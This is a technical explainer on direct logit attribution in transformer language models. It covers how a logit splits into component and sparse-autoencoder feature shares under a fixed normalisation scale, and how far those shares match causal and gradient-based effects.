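# Linear attribution of a model's output logit to its internal features, and how well it approximates causal effect

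## Logits, features and two meanings of contribution

Linear attribution is a method for explaining a language model's output. The model reads text and gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, as a candidate for the next token. Linear attribution splits one of these logits into a sum of shares, one for each internal part of the model that fed into it. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies what computations trained neural networks carry out.

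Shares take little compute to calculate, but a part's share can differ from its causal effect on the logit. People tend to assume that if a part added 3 to the logit, removing it would lower the logit by 3. This is only sometimes true, because later parts of the network take the outputs of earlier parts as input, and may amplify them, cancel them, or compensate when they are missing. We can partly work out from algebra how well a share predicts the effect of removing a part, but the rest requires experiments.

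### From a token to its logits

A fluent reader would complete the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model that interpretability researchers often use as a test case, splits the prompt into tokens and predicts the next token at each one. Its prediction at the last token, "to", is for the word that completes the prompt.

GPT-2 is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. For each token, it looks up a vector in an embedding matrix and adds a second vector for the token's position. In GPT-2 Small, these vectors have 768 numbers. Their sum is the initial state of the residual stream, which then passes through twelve blocks, each made of an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. Each layer computes an output from the stream and adds it back, so the stream is a running total.

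An attention layer in this model has twelve heads. Each head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions and writes the weighted sum of vectors from those positions into the stream at the current position. Only attention heads move information between positions, so some head has to bring "Mary" to the position of "to". The MLP layer works on one position at a time. It maps the stream to 3,072 neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron's value, and maps the result back to 768 numbers.

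After the last of $L$ blocks the stream is therefore a plain sum,

$$z^L = z^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left(a^l + m^l\right),$$

where $z^0$ is the embedding and $a^l$ and $m^l$ are the outputs of the attention and MLP layers in block $l$. A final normalisation then rescales the vector. In the simpler variant, RMSNorm, the model divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned constant; GPT-2's LayerNorm also subtracts the mean. Last comes the unembedding matrix, with one row per token in the vocabulary, about 50,000 of them. The logit for "Mary" is the dot product of the normalised stream with the row for "Mary", and that row is the token's readout direction.

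Everything in this last stretch is linear except the division in the normalisation, which keeps the output the same when the input vector is doubled. The other nonlinear steps are inside the layers, in the neurons, the attention weights and the normalisation that each layer applies to its input.

### Why researchers compare two logits

To turn logits into probabilities, the model exponentiates each one and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. Adding 1 to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so it does not change the probabilities. The baseline of a single logit is therefore arbitrary. A head that raises the logit of every token in the vocabulary by 1 would be credited with adding 1 to the logit for "Mary" without changing the prediction.

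The difference between two logits has no such baseline, because the constant cancels. As Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* points out, it equals the difference between the two log probabilities. It also isolates the model's choice between the two tokens. Many parts of the model affect whether a name should come next at all, but whatever raises the logits for "Mary" and "John" equally cancels in the subtraction. The readout direction becomes the difference of two rows of the unembedding matrix, and the attribution otherwise stays much the same.

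Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give another reason to prefer the logit difference to probability. A component that adds 2 to a logit adds 2 whatever the other components are doing, but the same addition may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They also warn that the difference can grow because the wrong answer's logit fell. If a run of the model favours the wrong answer, almost any indiscriminate damage will shift the difference towards the right one, so it helps to look at the two logits separately as well.

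An alternative is to centre the logits, as *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) does by subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary from each logit. This removes the arbitrary baseline, but a component that raises the logits of all names equally still counts as contributing to "Mary".

### The logit lens and the residual-stream view

The practice of applying a network's final readout to its middle layers goes back to *interpreting GPT* (2020), a post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. The post applies the output matrix to the 1,600-number vectors that a large version of GPT-2 produces partway through its 48 layers, as if the network ended there. Very early layers often gave nonsense, but by the middle the top prediction was frequently sensible, and later layers seemed to refine it. nostalgebraist named this method the logit lens and cautioned that it reveals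 only some of the information in the activations. In one of the post's examples, a passage repeats a phrase about the word "plasma", and the correct repetition appears only in the last few layers, although the network must have carried some record of the word all along.

A year later, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic set out the algebra in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). They described the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and holds the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. They also showed that each attention head adds its output to the stream independently. An attention layer is usually described as stacking its heads' results and multiplying the stack by one large matrix, but this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own block of the matrix and summing the products.

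With the heads separated, Elhage and colleagues could multiply out a whole small network into a sum of paths, each running from an input token to the logits. The shortest path goes directly from embedding to unembedding, bypassing every layer. It has access only to the current token, so it can do little more than capture which tokens tend to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack". They simplified drastically, using toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs and setting layer normalisation aside. Still, some neurons and heads appeared to delete what earlier layers had written, a hint that a component's output can mislead if taken at face value.

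Direct logit attribution combines the two ideas by applying the final readout to a single component's addition to the stream, whereas the logit lens applies it to the whole stream at some depth. Both methods assume that a vector represents the same thing whether an early or a late layer wrote it, and this assumption can fail badly. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gives no plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and attributes this partly to a drift in how features are represented from layer to layer. A later remedy is the Jacobian lens, introduced in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). According to *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, it multiplies by a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives, before applying the final normalisation and the unembedding.

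### Features and sparse autoencoders

Heads and neurons are built into the architecture, but they can be poor units of explanation. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suspect the cause is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. If so, we should look for directions in activation space. A feature in this sense is a learned direction together with its activation, a coefficient that varies with the input.

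Researchers usually find such directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its encoder multiplies an activation vector by a matrix, adds a bias and sets negative results to zero, producing a long list of feature activations. Its decoder multiplies each activation by that feature's direction and sums the results to reconstruct the vector. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the size of the activations, so that only a few features are active on any one input. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) applies the same method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a full-scale commercial model.

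With every term written out, as in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), the decomposition reads

$$x = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b + e.$$

Here $x$ is the true activation vector, $f_i$ the activation of feature $i$, $d_i$ its decoder direction, $b$ a bias that is the same on every input, and $e$ the error, the part of $x$ that the SAE failed to reconstruct. The error is still part of the model's activation, so it also contributes to the logit. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* sets it aside on the grounds that a good SAE captures the dominant structure. But the error's contribution to a particular logit depends on its component along the readout direction, and a small average error doesn't guarantee that this component is small.

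The list of features is also not unique. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that for activations lying along a single line, infinitely many SAEs reconstruct the data perfectly, and that two of them can use active directions that are nearly perpendicular. The choice of SAE can therefore change the attribution. Suppose the activation is (4, 0) and the readout direction is (1, 1), so the logit is 4. A feature's share of the logit is its activation times the dot product of its direction with the readout. One dictionary has the direction (1, 0), active at 4, and this feature gets the whole logit. Another has the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), both active at 2.5. They add up to the same (4, 0), but their shares are 3.5 and 0.5. Both attributions are exact, and a feature's share depends on the chosen dictionary as well as the model.

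### A share of the sum, or the difference it makes

A feature's contribution to a logit can mean the share of the sum that the feature supplies, or how far the logit would fall if the feature were absent. A small numerical example shows when the two agree.

Suppose feature A writes 3 units along the readout direction, and everything else written so far totals 2 units. A single later layer reads these amounts and adds its own output. We ignore normalisation for now.

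| What the later layer adds | Logit with A | Logit without A | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Half of the total it reads | 7.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Any excess of the total over 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Minus the amount of A | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 if A is missing, otherwise nothing | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Feature A directly contributes 3 to the logit in every case. When the later layer adds half of what it reads, removing A lowers the logit by 4.5. The direct contributions still sum to the logit, because the other 1.5 is counted in the layer's output. Crediting that 1.5 to A raises its share to 4.5, which equals the drop. This works for any linear layer, including one that writes minus A, where A's traced share is 3 − 3 = 0.

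With the threshold at 4, the logit of 6 can't be divided into shares that match the effects of removing each part. A supplies 3 units, the rest supplies 2, and the layer adds 1 only because both are present. Removing A therefore lowers the logit by 4, and removing the rest lowers it by 3. The drops sum to 7, which is more than the logit being divided.

The sum is even more misleading for the layer that compensates when A is missing. In the intact run this layer adds nothing, so the sum assigns A its full 3 and doesn't show that removing A would leave the logit unchanged. McGrath and colleagues use toy models of this kind, a quantity plus a function of it, to illustrate what they call erasure (the layer that writes minus A) and self-repair (the layer that compensates).

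### Direct, indirect and total effects

Causal inference distinguishes three effects of changing a part of a model. The total effect is the change in the output when everything downstream recomputes. The direct effect is the change when every other part keeps its original value, so the difference reaches the readout only by the direct path. The indirect effect is the change when the part keeps its original value at the readout but the later layers recompute as though it had changed. In the threshold example, counting drops as positive, removing A has a direct effect of 3, an indirect effect of 1 and a total effect of 4. With self-repair, the direct effect is 3, the indirect effect −3 and the total effect 0.

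*Successor Heads* (2023) describes how to measure an attention head's total, direct and indirect effects by replacing its output with a substitute, such as zero or an average. For the total effect, the rest of the model runs with the substitute in place. For the direct effect, the model runs normally, and the substitute replaces the head's output only at the end of the residual stream. For the indirect effect, the model runs with the substitute, and the original output replaces it at the end of the residual stream.

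A component's share under the final readout is its direct effect. McGrath and colleagues show that, with the final normalisation scale held fixed, reading a layer's output through the unembedding gives the size of the direct effect of setting that output to zero. A component at an earlier token position therefore has no direct effect on the prediction, however much the prediction depends on it, because an attention head has to carry its information to the position where the prediction is made.

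*Direct logit attribution* (Wendler, 2024) gives a two-line derivation of the split. If we ignore normalisation, the logits are $W_U(a + R(a))$, where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, $a$ is a head's output and $R(a)$ is the result of all later computation. By linearity this equals $W_U a + W_U R(a)$, and Wendler calls the first term the direct effect and the second the indirect effect. However, $R(a)$ includes whatever the later layers would have written without the head, so the indirect effect in the causal sense is the change in $W_U R(a)$ when $a$ changes, rather than the whole term.

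With the normalisation scale fixed, direct and indirect effects sum to the total. In a real model the scale changes, and for some neurons this change accounts for most of their effect. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) studies "entropy neurons", whose outputs barely align with the unembedding matrix. The experiment replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss, once with the final LayerNorm's denominator allowed to change and once with it frozen. The two results differed substantially for entropy neurons, but not significantly for randomly chosen ones. For some entropy neurons, the direct effect, measured with the denominator frozen, was only a small fraction of the total. An attribution that freezes the scale would miss these neurons, even though no further layer is between the last block and the logits.

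The two measures disagree more for whole layers. McGrath and colleagues computed both for every layer of a 7-billion-parameter model on prompts that call for a factual answer. They expected removing a layer to lower the logit by at least the layer's direct share, since the removal might also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller than that, and the two measures correlated poorly except in the late layers.

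Direct shares can still be a good guide to where to intervene. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, look for the attention heads that let a model answer from a relevant sentence in a long text when the answer shares no wording with that sentence. They score each head by how strongly its output from the sentence projects onto the answer's readout direction, minus a matching amount for the rest of the text. In the open-weight model Qwen3-8B, disabling the 50 top-scoring heads reduced answer quality, measured by overlap with the correct text, from 0.401 to 0.000. Disabling 50 heads chosen by the best earlier method, which ranks heads by where they attend, reduced it to 0.292.

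Two results from the same study should discourage reading the scores one head at a time. Heads with the most negative scores push towards the correct answer just as strongly, but mostly from elsewhere in the text, and disabling them did about as little harm as disabling random heads. When Gema and colleagues ranked heads by activation patching, which swaps in activations from another prompt and measures what changes, only two of the top ten in Qwen3-8B were also in the top ten by direct share.

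## Splitting a logit exactly at the final readout

Direct logit attribution relies on there being only one nonlinear step between the final residual stream and the logits, which is division by the normalisation scale. If we fix that scale at its value from the model's run, the logit splits exactly into a sum of contributions from each component, and each component's contribution splits exactly into a sum over its features.

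### The derivation

Call the final state of the residual stream $x$ and write it as the sum of everything the components added:

$$x = \sum_j c_j.$$

The $c_j$ are the token and position embeddings, the output of each attention head, the output of each MLP layer (or of each neuron, for a finer split), and the bias vectors that the layers add.

Next comes LayerNorm, which Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, write as

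$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the entries of $x$, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Subtracting the mean is linear, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. Multiplying by $\gamma$ is also linear, and $\beta$ is a constant. Dividing by $\sigma$ is not linear, because $\sigma$ depends on all the components together.

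So we run the model, record $\sigma$, and from then on treat it as an ordinary number. Let $w$ be the token's row of the unembedding matrix and $b_{\text{out}}$ the token's output bias, if the model has one. Multiply $w$ by $\gamma$ entry by entry, subtract the mean of the result, and call this vector $r$. It is the readout direction with the linear parts of LayerNorm absorbed into it. Then

$$\text{logit} = \sum_j \frac{c_j \cdot r}{\sigma} + \beta \cdot w + b_{\text{out}}.$$

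Each term of the sum is one component's share of the logit. The last two terms are the same on every prompt. To split a logit difference, we subtract one token's $r$ and constants from the other's. RMSNorm is simpler because it doesn't subtract a mean and has no $\beta$.

*Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026), a source code listing from the open-source interpretability library TransformerLens, contains code that centres each component if the model uses LayerNorm, divides it by the recorded scale and takes the dot product with the token's direction. According to a comment in the code, the recorded scale is reused because it belongs to the whole stream. Normalising each component separately would make a tiny component as long as a huge one, and the shares would no longer sum to the logit.

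For GPT-2 Small, the full list has 37,011 terms: 144 heads, 36,864 neurons, two embeddings and one accumulated bias vector. People who want only the heads can use the library to combine everything else into a "remainder" term. The library's attribution function leaves out the constant $b_{\text{out}}$, so even with every component included, the sum of the shares can differ from the logit by that amount.

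A head's contribution to the logit can be split further by token position, because the head's output is a weighted sum of vectors from earlier positions. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, use this split to study prompts where a user's instruction contradicts the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions and should take priority. For each head, they separately add up the contributions of the system prompt's tokens and the user's tokens to the logit of the first output token. In heads where the user's total is larger, they scale up the vectors copied from the system prompt and scale down those copied from the user's instruction. On one set of simple conflicts, this edit raised the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt from 6.8% to 83.5%.

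Zeng and colleagues ignore layer normalisation in their derivation. Leaving out the division by $\sigma$ matters little for their purpose, because they compare two contributions to the same head on the same prompt, and dividing both by the same positive number can't change which is larger. Leaving out $\gamma$ could change which is larger, unless the unembedding matrix already includes it.

### From components to features

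Suppose an SAE splits one component's output into features, $c = \sum_i f_i d_i + b + e$, in the notation of the previous section. Substituting this into the component's share gives

$$\frac{c \cdot r}{\sigma} = \sum_i \frac{f_i \,(d_i \cdot r)}{\sigma} + \frac{b \cdot r}{\sigma} + \frac{e \cdot r}{\sigma}.$$

As before, a feature's share is its activation times the projection of its decoder direction onto the readout direction, now divided by the scale. To recover the logit exactly, we need to add to the feature shares:

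- the share of the SAE's bias, $b \cdot r / \sigma$;
- the share of the SAE's error, $e \cdot r / \sigma$;
- the shares of all components that the SAE does not cover, including the layers' own bias vectors;
- the two constants, $\beta \cdot w$ and $b_{\text{out}}$.

An SAE trained on the final residual stream covers all the components, so the third item disappears. The second disappears only on inputs that the SAE reconstructs perfectly.

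The projection $d_i \cdot r$ depends only on the weights, so researchers can compute it once for every feature and token and list the tokens that each feature promotes. These lists often make sense, but a large projection is poor evidence that the model uses the connection between that feature and token.

Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* studies a model with a single layer and no normalisation, so its logits split exactly without any assumption about a normalisation scale. The model correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". Each logit is the sum of contributions from a direct path (the current token and its position), attention and the MLP. The direct path contributes most to "Mrs", attention to "ely" and the MLP to "ATION". "E" has the highest total because it is the only continuation that gets a fairly high contribution from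 all three.

The last token before the prediction is "IN", and its largest direct weight is to "utions". This continuation never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever the weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. The study attributes such interference weights to the model having to fit many connections into a residual stream of only 256 dimensions. Other large weights help the prediction. For example, a feature for Chinese text has its largest weights on the East Asian full stop and on the leading bytes of Chinese characters. But removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (the usual unit of a language model's loss). A share based on a harmful weight is as exact as any other, because it measures how much the weight contributed to the sum, whether or not that contribution is useful.

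### A worked example with two features

Fixing the scale makes the shares sum exactly to the logit, but it also makes them differ from the effects of removal. Two-dimensional vectors are enough to show this.

Suppose the first feature has direction (1, 0) and activation 3, and the second has direction (0, 1) and activation 4, so the state is (3, 4). Normalisation divides the state by its length, 5. If the readout direction is (2, 1), the logit is (3 × 2 + 4 × 1) / 5 = 2. The first feature's share is 6/5 = 1.2 and the second's is 4/5 = 0.8.

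| | State | Length | Logit | Drop in logit | Share of removed feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features present | (3, 4) | 5 | 2 | – | – |
| First feature removed | (0, 4) | 4 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Second feature removed | (3, 0) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.8 |

Removing the first feature lowers the logit by 1.0, a little less than its share of 1.2. Removing the second leaves the logit unchanged at 2, although its share was 0.8. Without the second feature, the state is shorter, so the model divides by 3 instead of 5. This raises the first feature's share from 1.2 to 2.0, which offsets the lost 0.8.

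The same thing happens in general. If $\sigma'$ is the scale after we remove component $c$, then

$$\text{drop} = \frac{c \cdot r}{\sigma} - \big((x - c) \cdot r\big)\left(\frac{1}{\sigma'} - \frac{1}{\sigma}\right).$$

The first term is the share. The second term is the change in the remaining components' score caused by the new scale. For the second feature, this change is 6 × (1/3 − 1/5) = 0.8, which cancels the share. If removing a component makes the state longer, because it was partly cancelling the others, the second term changes sign and the drop in the logit can exceed the share.

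A component can also have a share of zero and still move the logit through the scale. The entropy neurons of the previous section work this way, which Baroni and colleagues confirmed by replacing $\sigma$ with a constant in each normalisation of GPT-2, one at a time, fine-tuning the model as they went. GPT-2 Small still performed well, with a loss of 3.08 on held-out web text, against 3.01 for a copy with the same amount of fine-tuning and its normalisation intact. Setting any of the three strongest entropy neurons to its average raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without normalisation.

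### How far shares miss the direct effect

A share equals the direct effect if the LayerNorm scale is held fixed, as McGrath and colleagues do, but may not if the scale can change. Baroni and colleagues let it change. They subtract a head's output from the final state, recompute LayerNorm and measure the drop in the logit of the token that actually came next. They did this for every attention head of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 passages of 512 tokens.

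The average gap between share and measured effect was 49% of the average size of the effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). The gap was 58% in the copy that had extra fine-tuning but kept normalisation, and 0% in the model without normalisation, as it must be algebraically.

An error of half the effect is large for a method that people often describe as exact, but the error may be smaller for logit differences, which is how most people use the method. The correction in the formula above is proportional to the score of everything that remains. Suppose removing a head changes the scale by 1%. If the rest of the stream contributes 30 to a token's logit, the correction is about 0.3, which could easily be larger than the head's share. If the rest contributes 3 to a logit difference, the correction is about 0.03. Baroni and colleagues measured single logits, which include any baseline shared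 by all tokens, so their figure may not apply to logit differences.

A share therefore equals the direct effect only when the scale is held fixed. Shares are also measured relative to zero, so a component that writes nearly the same vector on every prompt can have a large share without helping to distinguish prompts.

A component's share of the logit also doesn't show how the component computed its output. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last token of a string, depending on the examples in the prompt. In models that saw mostly the copy-last task early in training, direct logit attribution credited copying the first token mainly to the second attention layer and copying the last token mainly to the second MLP layer. Ablation supported this attribution. Replacing the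 second attention layer's output with its average reduced accuracy to 2% on copying the first token and left it at 99% on copying the last.

Bruijns and colleagues note, however, that neither method shows how task information flows through the network, so they used activation patching to study this. They ran the model on a prompt whose examples pointed to the wrong task and replaced one activation at a time with its value from a run with the right examples. For copying the first token, the most important activation was the input to the attention layer's keys, the vectors that determine which positions the heads attend to. The shares could not have shown this, because direct logit attribution takes the attention weights as given and counts only what the heads write.

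### Splitting the readout direction

So far we have divided the state and kept the readout direction whole. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) divides the readout direction instead, because a token's row in the unembedding matrix mixes several meanings. The row for "bug" covers both insects and software faults, so a high score for "bug" doesn't show which meaning it reflects.

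Sparse Readout Prism fits an SAE to the rows of the unembedding matrix instead of to activations. Each token's row becomes

$$w_v = \bar{w} + \sum_k z_{v,k}\, u_k + \rho_v,$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the average row, the $u_k$ are readout feature directions common to all tokens, $z_{v,k}$ is the weight of feature $k$ in the row of token $v$, and $\rho_v$ is the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. In the main experiments, each row uses at most 256 features. If $h$ is the state after normalisation, the difference between the logits of tokens A and B is

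$$h \cdot (w_A - w_B) = \sum_k (z_{A,k} - z_{B,k})\,(h \cdot u_k) + h \cdot (\rho_A - \rho_B).$$

The average row cancels in a difference between two logits, but for a single logit it stays in the sum as an offset. The identity doesn't require holding the scale fixed, because $h$ enters whole, after the division. We need that assumption only if we also split $h$ into components.

In one example, Qwen3.5-2B, a small open-weight model, is given the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a". Its logit for "bug" is 20.37 higher than for "insect". The readout features account for 20.43 of this difference and the unreconstructed part for −0.06. One of the leading features has "defect" and "flaw" among its top tokens, another has "crash" and "panic", and a third has various forms of "debug". After "The child watched a tiny crawling", features for mosquitoes, bees and beetles raise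 the logit for "bug" relative to "error".

The sum is exact by construction when it includes the unreconstructed part, so the test is how much the features explain without it. He et al. measured this on 8,009 logit differences from six models. They count a difference as covered if the features alone give the right sign and an error of less than half its true size. Coverage ranged from 71.6% to 81.2% across the models, which was 8.9 to 17.3 percentage points higher than the best of six simpler decompositions. The median relative error was 10.1%, while the lowest among the simpler decompositions was 28.9%.

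Most of the failures occur when the true difference is small. The average error stays between 0.64 and 0.71 logits whether the true difference is small or large, so coverage rises from 23% among the smallest differences to 97% among the largest. This is a drawback because we often want to explain the choice between the model's top two tokens, whose logits tend to be close.

He and colleagues also removed single readout directions from $h$ and scored the result with the original unembedding matrix. For the ten largest contributions to each covered difference, the contributions explained 83% to 93% of the variation in the measured drops. But on the three Qwen3.5 models, the drops tended to be 1.3 to 1.7 times as large as the contributions. The main cause, which they isolated in two of these models, is that the directions overlap, so removing one feature's direction also removes part of its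 neighbours'. The test is lenient because the removal happens after the normalisation and no later computation can respond to it.

Combining this method with direct logit attribution gives a table of how much each component contributes through each readout feature. The table can show large opposing contributions that mostly cancel in a component's total. He and colleagues worked out such a table for a prompt about an unchecked source, where Qwen3.5-2B's logit for "verify" is 4.31 higher than its logit for "assume". Ordinary direct logit attribution assigns only 0.7 logits of this difference to the last layer. The share is small because the layer adds 3.5 logits through features for verifying and checking, but its contributions through other features cancel most of that.

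As with SAEs on activations, the split depends on the dictionary. When He and colleagues retrained the dictionary for Qwen3.5-2B from different random starting points, matched features had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.3 at the larger dictionary size. Groups of related tokens were more stable, and a new dictionary recovered about three quarters of the tokens that two earlier ones agreed on.

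Some models add another nonlinear step after the readout. The Gemma-4 models pass each logit $\ell$ through the function $30 \tanh(\ell/30)$, which keeps it between −30 and 30. He and colleagues left these models out of the six-model comparison because of this cap. The cap preserves the ranking of tokens but shrinks the differences between their logits. For example, logits of 30 and 20 become about 22.8 and 17.5, so a gap of 10 shrinks to about 5.4. The shares still sum exactly to the logit before the cap, but the model computes its probabilities from the capped logits.

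A dictionary with lower average error can still be worse at preserving the model's predictions. For Gemma-4-E2B, a larger dictionary captured 83% of the variation in the unembedding rows, up from 71% with a smaller one. But when He and colleagues replaced the real rows with the reconstructed ones, the model's top token stayed the same in only 33% of cases, down from 62% with the smaller dictionary.

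### Hewitt's objection

Splitting a logit this way depends on the residual stream being a sum. Many researchers go further and call the stream linear. Elhage and colleagues describe each layer as reading from the stream through one linear projection and writing to it by adding the output of another. In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt, a computer scientist at Columbia University, concludes that the stream is additive but not linear with respect to anything of much use to researchers.

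Hewitt starts from the same sum as the derivation above, in which the state at any layer is the sum of the earlier layers' outputs, each with weight 1. But the stream isn't linear in a useful sense. Adding a vector $v$ at some middle layer, as people do when they steer a model, doesn't change the final state by $v$ or by some simple function of $v$, because every later layer computes a new output from the changed stream. The sum of these new outputs can be almost anything. Hewitt attributes this mostly to the nonlinear functions in the MLP layers and to the normalisation.

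He adds that we can also write such a sum for an ordinary network, where each layer replaces the previous state. The current state is then a weighted sum of all the layers' outputs, with weight 1 on the latest and 0 on the others. If being able to write this sum were enough to make a network linear, every neural network would be linear.

Hewitt's argument does not refute direct logit attribution, which relies on a much weaker claim than the one he rejects. The method uses the layers' actual outputs from one run and requires linearity only between the normalised final state and the logits. Hewitt himself accepts that predictions are log-linear in the last layer, meaning that log probabilities are a linear function of the final state, up to a constant common to all tokens. As the two-feature example shows, however, the function is linear in the state after normalisation, and even a change to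 the last layer's output passes through the normalisation scale before it reaches the logits.

His comparison with ordinary networks is formally right but leaves out a practical difference. In a network without residual connections, direct logit attribution would always assign the whole logit to the last layer, which is correct but uninformative. In a transformer, the shares spread over many layers and differ from prompt to prompt, so they carry information about where the final vector came from.

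Whether an MLP layer's output splits exactly into its neurons' output vectors depends on where the model normalises. GPT-2 normalises the input to each layer but not the output, so the split is exact. Hewitt argues that the output isn't a linear combination of these vectors because a normalisation follows, as it does in his formula for the layer. In a model that normalises outputs as well as inputs, we would have to hold a second scale fixed.

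The objection fully applies when we use shares to predict the effect of removing or changing a component, because later terms in the sum will change too. How much this matters depends on the component's depth. If we change the last MLP layer, the only other thing that can change is the normalization scale, whereas changing an early attention head can affect nearly the whole network.

Hewitt recommends judging such methods by their results rather than by the architecture. The edits by Zeng and colleagues do well by this standard. The researchers changed vectors throughout the network and let every later layer respond, and the models' behaviour still moved in the intended direction, although the algebra did not guarantee this.

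## Extending attribution to earlier layers with a gradient

Direct logit attribution measures only what a feature writes along the readout direction. Features in early and middle layers mostly affect the logit through later layers, and their decoder directions may align poorly with the readout direction.

In a typical case from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), an 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The researchers wanted to know which layer 9 features at the token "Jordan" make the model favour "basketball" over "golf". The model makes its prediction several tokens later, at "of", so these features all have a direct share of zero. Some of them must still matter, because nothing else in the prompt points to basketball.

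### The formula

The researchers scored each feature by multiplying its activation by the dot product of its decoder direction with a gradient:

$$\text{attribution}_i = f_i \,(d_i \cdot \nabla_x y).$$

Here $y$ is the logit difference, $x$ is the residual stream at "Jordan" in layer 9, and $\nabla_x y$ is the vector of derivatives of $y$ with respect to the entries of $x$. Each derivative is the rate at which the logit difference changes when we change one entry slightly and recompute every later layer.

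One feature clearly had the highest attribution, and the texts that activate it most contain words such as "layup" and "point guard". The same procedure found a baseball feature for Babe Ruth and a tennis feature for Serena Williams. Features that respond to the ends of names, such as "Judas Priest", also had significant attributions for "Jordan" and "Ruth" but not for "Williams". The researchers suspected that the model had linked tennis to the first name "Serena" alone, so they tested a handful of athletes with their surnames changed to "Smith". The model kept its answer in exactly the cases where the name-ending features had low attributions before the change.

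The gradient takes in later layers through the chain rule. Suppose a single layer $h$ follows $x$ at the same position, and hold the final normalisation scale $\sigma$ fixed. The final state is $x + h(x)$, so

$$\nabla_x y = \frac{r + J_h^\top r}{\sigma},$$

where $r$ is the readout direction for the logit difference and $J_h$ is the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. The first term gives the feature's direct share. The second credits the feature with its effect on the layer's output, to first order.

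With more layers, the gradient has one term for every path from the feature to the logit, where a path goes either through or around each layer. GPT-2 Small has 24 attention and MLP layers, so there are $2^{24}$ paths from its start, or about 17 million, even before we count separate heads and positions. The gradient sums over all of them without our having to list them. In the basketball example, Anthropic looked for heads on these paths and found many that convert the basketball feature into a higher logit for "basketball" than for "golf", with the top five in layers 11, 13 and 14. The same heads produce baseball words from the baseball feature.

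After the last layer, no $h$ remains. If we hold the normalisation scale fixed, the gradient is then $r/\sigma$ and the attribution is $f_i (d_i \cdot r)/\sigma$, the feature's direct share. Direct logit attribution is therefore a special case of the gradient formula.

### Where the formula comes from

First-order attribution estimates what would happen if we changed a feature's activation from $f_i$ to some replacement value $f_i'$ and left everything else in $x$ alone, including the SAE's error. The state would move from $x$ to $x' = x - (f_i - f_i')\,d_i$. A Taylor expansion of $y$ around $x$ gives the drop in the logit difference:

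$$y(x) - y(x') = (f_i - f_i')\,(d_i \cdot \nabla_x y) - \tfrac{1}{2}(f_i - f_i')^2\, d_i^\top H d_i + \dots$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. First-order attribution keeps only the first term, which is the formula above when the replacement value is zero. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) adds an estimate of the second term as a correction.

The exact drop equals the distance $f_i - f_i'$ times the average slope of $y$ along the line between the two states. The formula instead uses the slope at one end of that line, so it is accurate if the slope stays nearly constant between the actual and the replacement value. This is usually true for a small change, and it can be true for a large one if the later layers respond linearly. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out that the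 estimate is poor on the plateau of a sigmoid, an S-shaped function. The slope there is almost zero, so the estimate is too, even if the replacement value lies at the bottom of the S and the exact drop is large. One remedy is integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points along the line.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) measured how far the state can move along a feature's direction before the estimate fails. In four models, the study pushed the state up and down along the direction and compared the average response per unit with the gradient. For small steps, a quarter of the usual variation along the direction, the two were almost identical. For steps scaled to the feature's largest observed activation, they still had the same sign for nearly all features. At five times that size, the response was off by more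 than half for most features. This test is easier for the formula to pass than removing a feature would be, because averaging an upward and a downward push cancels the second-order term.

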